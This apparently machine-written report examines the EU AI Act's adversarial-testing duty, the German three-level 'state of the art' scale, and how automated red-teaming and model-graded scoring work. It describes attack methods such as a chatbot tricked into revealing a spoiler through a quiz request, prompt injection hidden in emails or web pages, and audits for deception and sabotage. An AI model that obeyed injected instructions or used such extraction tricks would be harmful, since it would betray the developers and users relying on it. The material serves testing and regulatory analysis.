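# Automated red-teaming and model-graded scoring under state-of-the-art testing duties for AI models

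## The legal duty to test and the two automated methods

Automated red-teaming tests an AI model with hostile inputs written by another AI system or a search algorithm. Model-graded scoring uses an AI model to judge whether the responses are harmful. Developers of the most capable AI models use both to find out what a model will do when someone tries to make it misbehave. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models and requires their evaluation to reflect the "state of the art". It does not settle whether tests that AI systems both run and grade are good enough.

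### Article 55 and the companies it binds

Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider, the company that places a model on the EU market, to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text on its page *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should carry out the evaluations in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testing may be internal or done by independent outside testers. The rest of Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

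The clause names no testing method and does not mention cost. The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" could describe both the protocols and the tools, or only the tools. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models takes the narrower reading, paraphrasing the duty as one to use "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". Software that writes attacks or scores answers is a tool, so the standard applies to it under either reading. The level the standard requires is less clear. In German law, for instance, "state of the art" is the middle of three levels, above the methods that most practitioners already accept and below the latest scientific knowledge. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

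Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Alongside the provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, with effects on the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main examples: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights. An ordinary reader could not tell a dangerous answer from a useless one for several of these risks, which is a large part of why scoring is difficult.

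In practice, whether a model belongs to the class depends mostly on computing power. The Act presumes that a model belongs once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In July 2025 CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class, and developers have since replaced all of them with stronger models. The European Commission says that a provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider may argue that the model does not belong in the class despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The rules cover companies outside the EU if they offer the model there, and a free and open-source license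 gives no exemption from Article 55.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has only had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can request information, request access to a model for evaluations, require risk mitigation, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and issue fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The power to request access probably matters most for automated testing, because it would let the Office run its own attacks on a model and compare the results with the provider's. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

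The Office still turns first to "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, but it has begun to use formal tools. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

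The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the wording of Article 55 or the dates on which the testing duty and its enforcement began, but it revised the rules on the document that most providers use to show that they comply.

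### The Code of Practice

That document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool. Its Safety and Security chapter is meant for the few companies under Article 55. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

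Signing the Code of Practice gives a provider less protection than complying with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Complying with that standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators start from the assumption that the company has met the duties the standard covers. Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amendment states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts CSET's claim that the Code carries this presumption and that the presumption is a strong incentive to sign. Because codes do not grant the presumption, the amendment removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. The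 Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and it has found the Code adequate.

So a signatory has a recognized way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that its tests fell short. The Code lists adversarial testing among its evaluation methods and expects evaluations to be "state of the art," the same undefined phrase.

### Red-teaming as a pipeline

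Developers usually call adversarial testing red-teaming. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, defines it as an evaluation that looks for vulnerabilities in a generative model by "attacking" it with prompts to see whether it produces harmful content. Ofcom divides the work into four steps: an organization sets up a team and its objectives, the team writes attacks and enters them into the model, someone analyzes the outputs to see which attacks worked, and the organization acts on the findings. People can do all four steps by hand, but automation mostly concerns the second and third.

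In an automated version, an attacker model writes an attempt, the target model (the one under test) answers it, and another AI model, the grader, scores the answer. Research papers also call the grader a judge or an autograder.

In a hypothetical example, a bookshop runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels, and its developer has instructed it never to reveal the murderer. The attacker model receives a plain-language goal to get the chatbot to name the murderer in a particular novel. It first sends a direct question, which the chatbot refuses to answer. The attacker receives that refusal as input and then requests a book-club quiz with an answer sheet. The chatbot produces the quiz, and one of the answers names the murderer. The grader, which takes no part in the conversation, receives the goal, the chatbot's response and a written rule for what counts as a spoiler, and it classifies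 the response as a spoiler.

Repeating this for ten novels with twenty attempts each gives 200 attempts. If the grader marks 30 responses as spoilers, the attack success rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. But if those 30 responses involve six of the ten novels, a developer who counts goals instead of attempts would report six out of ten, or 60%. Both figures are attack success rates, so a reader needs to know the denominator to judge how well the chatbot withholds spoilers.

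### Writing attacks and grading answers

The attacker and the grader fail in different ways, and either can be used without the other. Experts can read what an attacker model has extracted, or a grader can score attacks that people wrote.

Suppose that in 10 of the 30 flagged responses the chatbot had made up an ending and named the wrong killer. A grader that didn't know the plots would count these as spoilers, and the true rate would be 10%, not 15%. A grader that knows little virology could make the same mistake with a confident laboratory protocol that would never work. The grader could also miss a response that reveals the killer by clearing every other suspect. Its mistakes can therefore raise or lower the reported rate.

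The attacker's failures mostly lower the success rate. In the example, the chatbot did not reveal the endings of four of the novels. It may protect those endings well, or the attacker may never have tried asking for the plot in Portuguese. The success rate is the same in both cases. To audit the grader, a developer can have someone who knows the novels rescore a sample of the 200 transcripts. The attacker is much harder to check, because an attack it never wrote leaves no transcript. The best available check is to run other attackers, human or automated, against the same target and see what they find. A weak attacker and a grader that counts too many successes can also offset each other and produce a rate that looks about right.

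Both methods differ from a fixed benchmark with an answer key, which works like a multiple-choice exam. Every model gets the same questions, and a short program compares each answer with the correct one. The test does not adapt to the model, and grading it requires no judgment. Many safety benchmarks fall in between. Ofcom describes one that uses automated grading but no attacker. The industry consortium MLCommons released it as a proof of concept in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prepared prompts in 13 categories of harm. An open question about self-harm has no answer key, so MLCommons used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to assess the responses.

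Article 55 imposes a duty to follow "standardised protocols" that expressly includes adversarial testing, but red-teaming is hard to standardise. Benchmarks use identical prompts, which makes models easy to compare. Red-teamers change their prompts as they learn where a model is weak, and Ofcom notes that this makes one exercise hard to compare with another. In 2024, Ofcom also found no industry standards for good red-teaming. Automation may help because a developer can run the same attacker, with the same settings and grader, against every model it builds. The procedure then stays fixed, although the individual attacks still vary with the target's answers.

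### Why developers automate

Developers usually automate testing for reasons of volume, speed and cost, and standardization is a side benefit. If a person needed five minutes to write one attack and read the reply, the 200 attempts on the bookshop chatbot would take about 17 hours. A test with 20,000 attempts would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and the developer might want to repeat it after every significant change to the model. The Code of Practice calls for lighter evaluations at set points over a model's life, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives automated evaluations as an example. An attacker model and a grader can work through thousands of attempts in parallel, and the main expense is computing time.

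Red-teaming can expose testers to upsetting material, and Ofcom observes that the amount depends partly on how far a company has automated the exercise. Ofcom also warns that human reviewers may miss or misjudge harmful content, especially when they have little experience, though it adds that automated classifiers make mistakes too.

Despite these advantages, two legal questions remain. The first is whether testing with an AI attacker and an AI grader satisfies a duty to evaluate models by the state of the art when that duty does not mention cost. The second is whether, under a different law that allows the expense of a measure to count, a developer may use the two methods in place of the virologist or security researcher who would otherwise write the attacks and read the answers.

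## The three levels of technical maturity in law

Germany's three-level scale of technical maturity, with "state of the art" as the middle level, goes back to a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for this kind of reactor and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

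In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It reasoned that rigid safety rules would hold back both technical progress and the protection of citizens, while an open phrase lets the authorities adjust their demands as knowledge grows. The drawback is that agencies and courts have to work out what the phrase requires. To show what choices a legislature has, the court compared three phrases of increasing strictness. The case concerned the strictest phrase, so the court did not have to apply "state of the art". Lawyers nevertheless built a general scheme on the comparison, which takes up only a few sentences of the decision.

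### What each level requires

A technique belongs to the generally accepted rules of technology if it has proven itself in practice and most practitioners accept it, even if better techniques are available. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, traces the idea to building law, where it meant the dominant opinion among technical experts. A judge can apply this level fairly easily by finding out what most practitioners think. Written standards help because German law presumes that a standard from DIN, the national standards body, states the accepted rule, though a party can rebut the presumption. KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, cites in *Standardization and the state of the art* a 1998 Federal Supreme Court ruling that DIN standards may also lag behind accepted practice. The Constitutional Court objected to this level because accepted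 practice itself lags behind technology.

The state-of-the-art standard avoids that lag because it requires neither general recognition nor practical confirmation. A technique can qualify while most of the industry still uses something older. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised that this makes the facts harder to establish, because a judge can no longer rely on the majority opinion among engineers and has to decide which side is right when they disagree.

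The court did not say how much practical experience a technique needs at this level. Germany's emissions-control statute, which Schmitz quotes, defines the state of the art as the development stage of advanced processes that indicates their "practical suitability". It gives special consideration to comparable processes that have already succeeded in operation. A good operating record is therefore strong evidence that a technique is state of the art, but not a requirement, if the statute is read together with the court's words.

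The state of science and technology is the strictest level. According to Schmitz, it requires the latest scientific knowledge, even if no one can yet put that knowledge into practice or buy the result. KAN instead describes this level as "what is technically feasible at the present time". If scientists think a safeguard is necessary but engineers do not yet know how to build it, an authority could refuse a reactor license under Schmitz's wording but not under KAN's. Schmitz's version fits the three-level scale better, because a level limited to what is feasible now would barely differ from the state of the art.

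In everyday use, the two lower levels are not clearly separated. *Implementing the “state of the art”*, a guidance page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), says companies can determine the state of the art from existing DIN and ISO standards or from models proven in practice, which are the usual signs of a generally accepted rule. The IT security association TeleTrusT (2023) complains that courts and the public regularly confuse the three terms. The confusion could matter for Article 55, because a future harmonised standard for model evaluation might record what most providers already do. KAN argues that committees may not settle for the lowest common denominator when members disagree, and that a standard must reflect the state of the art at least on the day of publication; even a standard that does so starts to go out of date once it is published.

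### Schmitz's argument for using the scale in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's rules on network security, medical devices, radio equipment and machinery all use "state of the art" without defining it. Schmitz proposes filling the gap with the German scale, arguing that the Constitutional Court described the levels in the abstract, without tying them to nuclear power, so they fit any field of technology and can work at EU level too. EU legislators, like German ones, have reason to leave the phrase open, since a fixed technical requirement would soon be out of date.

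This establishes that an EU court could use the scale, but not that it must. A German ruling on a German statute does not bind the Court of Justice, and Schmitz was writing about IT security, where companies buy most of their protection from vendors. The Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, as summarized by KAN, provides some support from the EU itself. It counts a technical solution as state of the art if it uses the most effective means and is generally available on the market, and it does not require manufacturers to adopt solutions that are still in development. This is close to the German middle level, except that the guide also includes reasonable cost as a criterion.

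Schmitz excludes cost from the definition of the state of the art. The GDPR lists the cost of implementation as a separate factor, and Schmitz infers from this that the state of the art is "purely objective", meaning that it depends on what the market offers in general and not on a particular company's means. A startup with thirty employees and a company the size of Google therefore face the same state of the art. If a statute lets cost count, the startup may argue that it is required to do less than the state of the art, but not that the state of the art is lower for small firms.

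Schmitz is not wholly consistent on this point. One passage equates the state of the art with at least the best technique available "to the operator in question", which would make the standard depend on the firm, but the rest of the chapter suggests that it does not. Schmitz allows that a proprietary tool may not count as available in the strict sense if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. This exception concerns the conditions of supply, so a buyer's lack of money would not make a tool unavailable.

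### How TeleTrusT scores a measure

Companies still need a way to find out which level a given technique has reached, and TeleTrusT has the most developed procedure for this. Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 required operators of critical infrastructure to meet the state of the art but didn't specify what that was, so TeleTrusT set up a task force to work out what it meant in practice. The first guide dates from 2016, according to TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*. The guide has no legal force, but *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that auditors, purchasers and supervisory authorities often refer to it.

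The procedure described here comes from the 2023 English edition. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports that TeleTrusT published a completely revised edition in 2025.

TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the commercially available procedures, equipment or operating methods that are most effective in achieving the legal protection objectives. To place a security measure on the maturity scale, a contributor fills in a template of simple questions about recognition by experts and proof in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level of the scale, and the contributor has to justify the choice. No single question decides the level, because each covers only part of the assessment.

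Each answer is worth a number of points, and TeleTrusT averages them. In an invented example, an answer is worth 1 point if it fits the research stage, 2 if it fits the state of the art and 3 if it fits the generally accepted rules. A measure whose answers are worth 3, 3 and 2 on recognition averages about 2.7, and if they are worth 1, 2 and 2 on proof in practice, it averages about 1.7. Experts think highly of this measure, but it has a short record. An average can hide conflicting answers, since a 1 and a 3 average the same as two 2s, so readers should look at the written justifications as well as the score.

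The two averages give a measure's position on a chart, with recognition by experts on the vertical axis and proof in practice on the horizontal axis. A vertical line marks market entry. Measures to the left of the line are still at the research stage, even if experts already recognize them. The state of the art begins to the right of the line and gradually merges into the generally accepted rules as recognition and proof in practice increase. Experts hardly recognize the measures at the bottom of the chart, or no longer recognize them.

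UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a slide deck from an Austrian consultancy that belongs to the task force, places multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) within the state of the art. As a constructed example, post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) falls short of it.

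IT security experts rate each contribution anonymously on an online platform, and a panel from the task force then discusses the results and agrees on a verdict. If the panel rejects a contribution, it gives reasons, and the contributor may revise and resubmit it. Most of the task force's members come from companies that sell security products or advice, so they have a commercial interest in what counts as state of the art. Anonymous rating reduces the pressure on individual reviewers but does not remove that interest.

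A measure moves between levels over time. It starts in research, becomes state of the art when someone brings it to market, and joins the generally accepted rules as it spreads and experts come to take it for granted. If experts lose confidence in it, companies should stop using it, even if vendors still sell it. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), an earlier German edition, listed only the first three stages, and a later edition added disuse. In the 2023 edition, the typical causes of disuse are that an attacker has compromised the measure or the manufacturer has ended support.

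Because of this movement, a company can fall below the state of the art without changing anything. TeleTrusT therefore says that one assessment followed by routine software updates is not enough. The company has to use a transparent method to compare its measure with the alternatives on the market at regular intervals.

One weak point of the procedure, when applied to tests of AI models, is its reliance on market entry. TeleTrusT calls the step from research to the state of the art relatively easy to identify, which is true for a firewall because it has a release date and a price. But researchers often publish an evaluation method as a paper with free code, and a company may use one internally for years without selling it. Presumably, free code that anyone can run is "available" in the relevant sense and an internal method is not, but the definition refers to trade in goods and services and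 does not settle the point.

The larger problem is that the score does not measure whether a method works. TeleTrusT assumes that each measure suits its purpose and does not check this in individual cases. Its questions cover what experts think of a measure and how well proven it is in practice. That may be good enough for security products, because a bad lock eventually lets in a burglar and people notice. A bad test makes an unsafe model look safe, and nobody notices until the model causes harm. Years of uneventful use are therefore much weaker evidence that a test works than that a lock does.

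### The definitions in the Code of Practice

The glossary in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the processes and methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best for assessing and mitigating those risks. The glossary also mentions "more innovative" measures that go beyond the state of the art, so the Code has three levels as well.

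| | German maturity scale | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | Generally accepted rules of technology: proven in practice and accepted by most practitioners | Best practice: accepted among providers as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| Middle level | State of the art: the most effective technique available on the market | State of the art: the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
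| Highest level | State of science and technology: the latest scientific knowledge, practicable or not | More innovative measures that go beyond the state of the art |

The rows match less well than they seem to. The lowest level of the German scale depends on the opinion of a whole profession and requires a record in practice. The Code's lowest level depends only on the opinion of the providers, a handful of companies that have to pass the tests in question, and requires no such record. Schmitz saw a similar difficulty in IT security, where industry associations may propose standards for their own sectors. They have an interest in getting approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

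The Code's middle level, state of the art, includes the forefront of research and does not require a method to be on the market, so it covers techniques that TeleTrusT would place before market entry. On a literal reading, if every provider adopted the best method and accepted it as the best, it would become best practice and cease to be state of the art, even if nothing better existed. Under the German scale it could remain state of the art, because the test there is effectiveness rather than distance from what others do.

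The Code generally requires "appropriate" measures, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. These measures may come from any of the three levels, but the signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must record why they chose a best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and show that record to the AI Office on request. CSET judged that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice.

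The requirements for model evaluations are more specific. During a full risk assessment, a signatory must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out what the model can do and to test whether its safeguards hold, including under attack. When drawing out the model's capabilities, it must also match the skill of the people who might realistically misuse the model. Every evaluation in the assessment also needs internal validity (the result is accurate within the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behavior outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). Unlike TeleTrusT's score, these requirements apply to the quality of the method itself, regardless of what experts or competitors think of it.

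The glossary applies to the Code and does not define the terms in Article 55. A court could therefore interpret Article 55 using the Code's definition, something like the German scale, or another standard. The choice would affect results, as three hypothetical test methods show.

### Three invented test methods

Suppose every provider gives its models the same 500 written questions about toxic chemicals to judge whether the models could help a poisoner. The providers have done this for years and regard it as the best way to measure the risk. Nobody has checked whether models with higher scores give a poisoner more help.

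Under the Code, this method is best practice because providers accept it as such, and for the same reason it is not state of the art. Its place on the German scale is uncertain. Most practitioners accept it, but a generally accepted rule must also have stood the test of practice, and constant use without checking the results hardly counts as a test. On a strict view, the method does not reach even the lowest level. A TeleTrusT panel that took long use as proof would put it near the top right of the chart, among the best-established measures. To count as state of the art, it would have to be the most effective method available, and nobody has evidence that it is. The most direct objection to it would come from the Code's validity requirements, which would apply even if every competitor used the same 500 questions.

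Suppose one laboratory has a much better test. Untrained volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, some with the model's help and some without. The laboratory has shown over several years that the difference between the groups' results predicts well how much real assistance the model gives. It keeps the protocol secret and does not sell it.

The two schemes classify the secret test differently. TeleTrusT's definition covers only what is available on the market, so the test stays at the research stage however good the evidence for it, and a state-of-the-art duty doesn't require any company to use it. Even the laboratory that owns it could meet the duty by using the best test on the market instead. Under the Code, the test belongs to the forefront of research and technology, so it is state of the art immediately, and its owner would find it hard to justify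 using anything weaker.

The Code is less clear about the laboratory's competitors. Its glossary does not mention availability, but it would be strange to fault a company for not using a protocol it cannot obtain. A sensible reading would hold competitors to the best method they could obtain or build. The Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods, but it does not oblige the laboratory to share this one. The laboratory would still have to show that its results are reproducible, for instance by letting independent parties repeat the test or by releasing enough material to the AI Office. If it published the protocol, the test would meet TeleTrusT's threshold as well, and the schemes would largely agree.

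Finally, suppose a standards body has written the 500 questions into a published standard, and a researcher then finds the questions and answers in the training data of most current models. The models may be reciting memorized answers, so their scores no longer measure their knowledge of chemistry.

On TeleTrusT's chart, the method should drop to the bottom, where companies have to abandon it. But the vertical axis measures expert opinion, which may take a year or two to change, and the standard stays in print in the meantime. Until then, a company could cite the standard and rely on the presumption that it states the accepted rule. An opponent could rebut that presumption with the researcher's findings, supported by the 1998 ruling on outdated DIN standards. The company's case would be even weaker under a state-of-the-art duty, because wide acceptance does not establish that a method is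 state of the art, and a sounder test may already be on the market.

The Code's definition of best practice has the same weakness, because providers might keep accepting the questions as long as their competitors did. Its validity requirements, however, don't depend on anyone's opinion. The European Commission's glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to demonstrate internal validity, so a signatory that kept relying on the leaked questions would have trouble defending its evaluation once the leak became known.

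## How AI systems generate attacks and what their results prove

Attacker models differ in what they search over and in the signal that guides the search, and both affect which weaknesses a test can find.

### Sampling and refinement

The simplest design samples questions from a language model and keeps the ones that make the target model fail. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues tried this on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They prompted a copy of the chatbot's underlying model to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million distinct questions. A smaller model trained to recognize offensive text then scored the chatbot's replies and flagged 3.7% of them, a little over 18,000. This kind of search doesn't use earlier results to choose new questions, so later questions are no more likely to cause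 a failure than earlier ones, and rare failures turn up only because the sample is so large.

In refinement, the attacker repeatedly revises a single attack, using the target's reply and often a score from the grader. The bookshop attacker did this when it followed a refused question with a request for a quiz. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured the benefit of this feedback. An attacker could query the target a fixed number of times, either in independent attempts or in a sequence where it saw each result. The sequence succeeded more often, especially when the attacker had many queries.

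### Training the attacker

Refinement improves an attack without changing the attacker model. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model, using the grader's score as a reward, so the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of attack that score well. Training therefore searches for better ways of writing attacks in general.

Perez and colleagues also tried this, with a penalty that kept the attacker's wording close to that of the original model. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. A developer who looked only at success rates would prefer this attacker to plain sampling, although it tried a much narrower range of questions.

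The narrowing also occurs with newer training methods. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times, rewarding it only for successful attacks. After 24 updates, the attacks on each harmful behavior had only 61–63% of the spread they had before training, yet the success rate was still rising. Evaluators therefore can't detect the narrowing from the success rate.

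Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by training their attacker, GPT-Red, against many targets at once. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the target reads during a task, such as an email or web page. It receives a reward for each valid success, while the targets train at the same time and receive rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. In early runs with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. With several targets that were robust to different attacks, it had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine targets did not always work when the researchers replayed them on the other eight.

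OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, but GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns and on jailbreaks, which try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Jailbreaks are more relevant to chemical and biological risks than prompt injection is, so a strong GPT-Red result on prompt injection provides little evidence about those risks.

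### A general-purpose attacker

Many attacker models learn from a classifier for unsafe content, so they learn to elicit whatever that classifier recognizes. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) set out to build an attacker that accepts any goal in plain language, even one for which no good grader exists during training.

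The attack-generating model began as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and was trained on 15 goals, most of which concerned toxic text such as insults, slurs and threats. Six technical goals, including malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages, were held out of training. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging success, which a grader applied during training. A successful attack received a reward of 1, a failed attack 0, and output too garbled to contain an attack −0.2.

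On the training goals, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, against 34% for the same model before training. On goals held back from training, it succeeded 29% of the time, against 21% before training, and another trained version reached 38%. Some of the skill therefore carried over, but it is hard to say how much because the scoring method also changed. An AI grader with rubrics scored the training goals, while detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, scored the held-back goals by matching fixed patterns in the text. Such detectors can miss a success that takes an unexpected form or count an unfamiliar kind of refusal as a success.

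For some of the held-back goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training. This happened because the automatic step that expanded each goal into prompts had changed the goal so much that the attacker pursued one thing while the detector looked for another. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the targets were safe, but they had not resisted especially well.

Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human scoring, but judging the held-back goals takes specialist knowledge. They trained only one attacker model and did not train or test it specifically for languages other than English. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied on average than those of the untrained model. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse.

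### Searching for variety

Another family of designs builds variety into the search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one of them, Rainbow Teaming, which keeps attacks in a grid with, for example, risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. The method takes an attack from the grid, adapts it to a different cell, and tries it on the target. A grader compares the target's reply with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and the cell keeps whichever attack produced the more harmful reply. An attack that works for one risk often needs only small changes to work for another, so a successful attack in one cell helps to fill the others.

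*T-MAP* (2026) applies the same kind of grid to agents that use tools, where the grader has to judge a whole sequence of actions. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over labeled strategies instead of raw wording. This narrows the search, but developers can sort the findings by strategy and decide what to fix first.

A grid also shows a developer which combinations of risk and attack style produced nothing, but it omits any risk or style that nobody listed.

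### Audits of behavior

Audits look for both cooperation with harmful requests and misconduct that nobody directly requested, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a "seed instruction" that describes what to test. The attacker model, which Petri calls the auditor, then invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If the target refuses or shows suspicion, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A grader then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception.

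Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over the tool's development in May 2026. Much of the later work aims to make the scenarios more believable. An add-on that Anthropic calls Dish runs the target with its real standing instructions, inside the software that normally surrounds it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor takes over partway through harmless coding sessions taken from public records.

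### How instructions shape the findings

People write the seeds, so they decide much of what an audit can find. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came with 181 seeds and a warning that its scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behavior, and that number is "largely arbitrary". A developer could halve a model's deception score by adding enough seeds that give the model no reason to deceive.

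The auditor's instructions can also affect the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used a Petri-based system to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers had told the auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made innocent tasks objectionable. In one case, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught models to solve students' homework instead of helping students learn. The target models sometimes refused these altered tasks, which raised the refusal rate.

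Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured such effects more systematically in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They reviewed 228 manual and automated red-teaming exercises and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length and whether they defined harm. They took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical health and psychological health) at three levels of detail. The same attacker produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers ran every attack against five targets. An AI grader scored the roughly 20,800 usable responses out of 22,500.

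| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / by subtype / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages in the first row combine opposite patterns. More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most specific instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm. The rest of the table is weaker evidence of cause and effect because the examples and definitions came with the original five texts, and other differences between those texts may explain part of the gap.

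Feffer and colleagues also estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target. Both figures are rough because they rest on only three kinds of harm and five targets, but they suggest that a success rate depends nearly as much on what the testers asked for as on the model they tested. The researchers write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and they want testers to publish their instructions or at least describe them. This seems sensible under Article 55 as well, since a regulator could learn little from a documented success rate without the instructions used to produce it.

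### What zero successes show

A single attack that gets the target to give real help with a weapon shows that the target has that weakness, even if a thousand earlier attempts failed, provided someone competent confirms the success. In the sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues reviewed by hand a subset of the transcripts that the grader had flagged as sabotage, and every transcript they reviewed was a false alarm.

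A run without successes is much weaker evidence. If attacks of a given kind succeed at a true rate *p*, the chance that 3,000 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible after 3,000 failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For *n* independent attempts without a success, the bound is about 3/*n*.

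A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. People who made a million similar attempts would succeed about 1,000 times.

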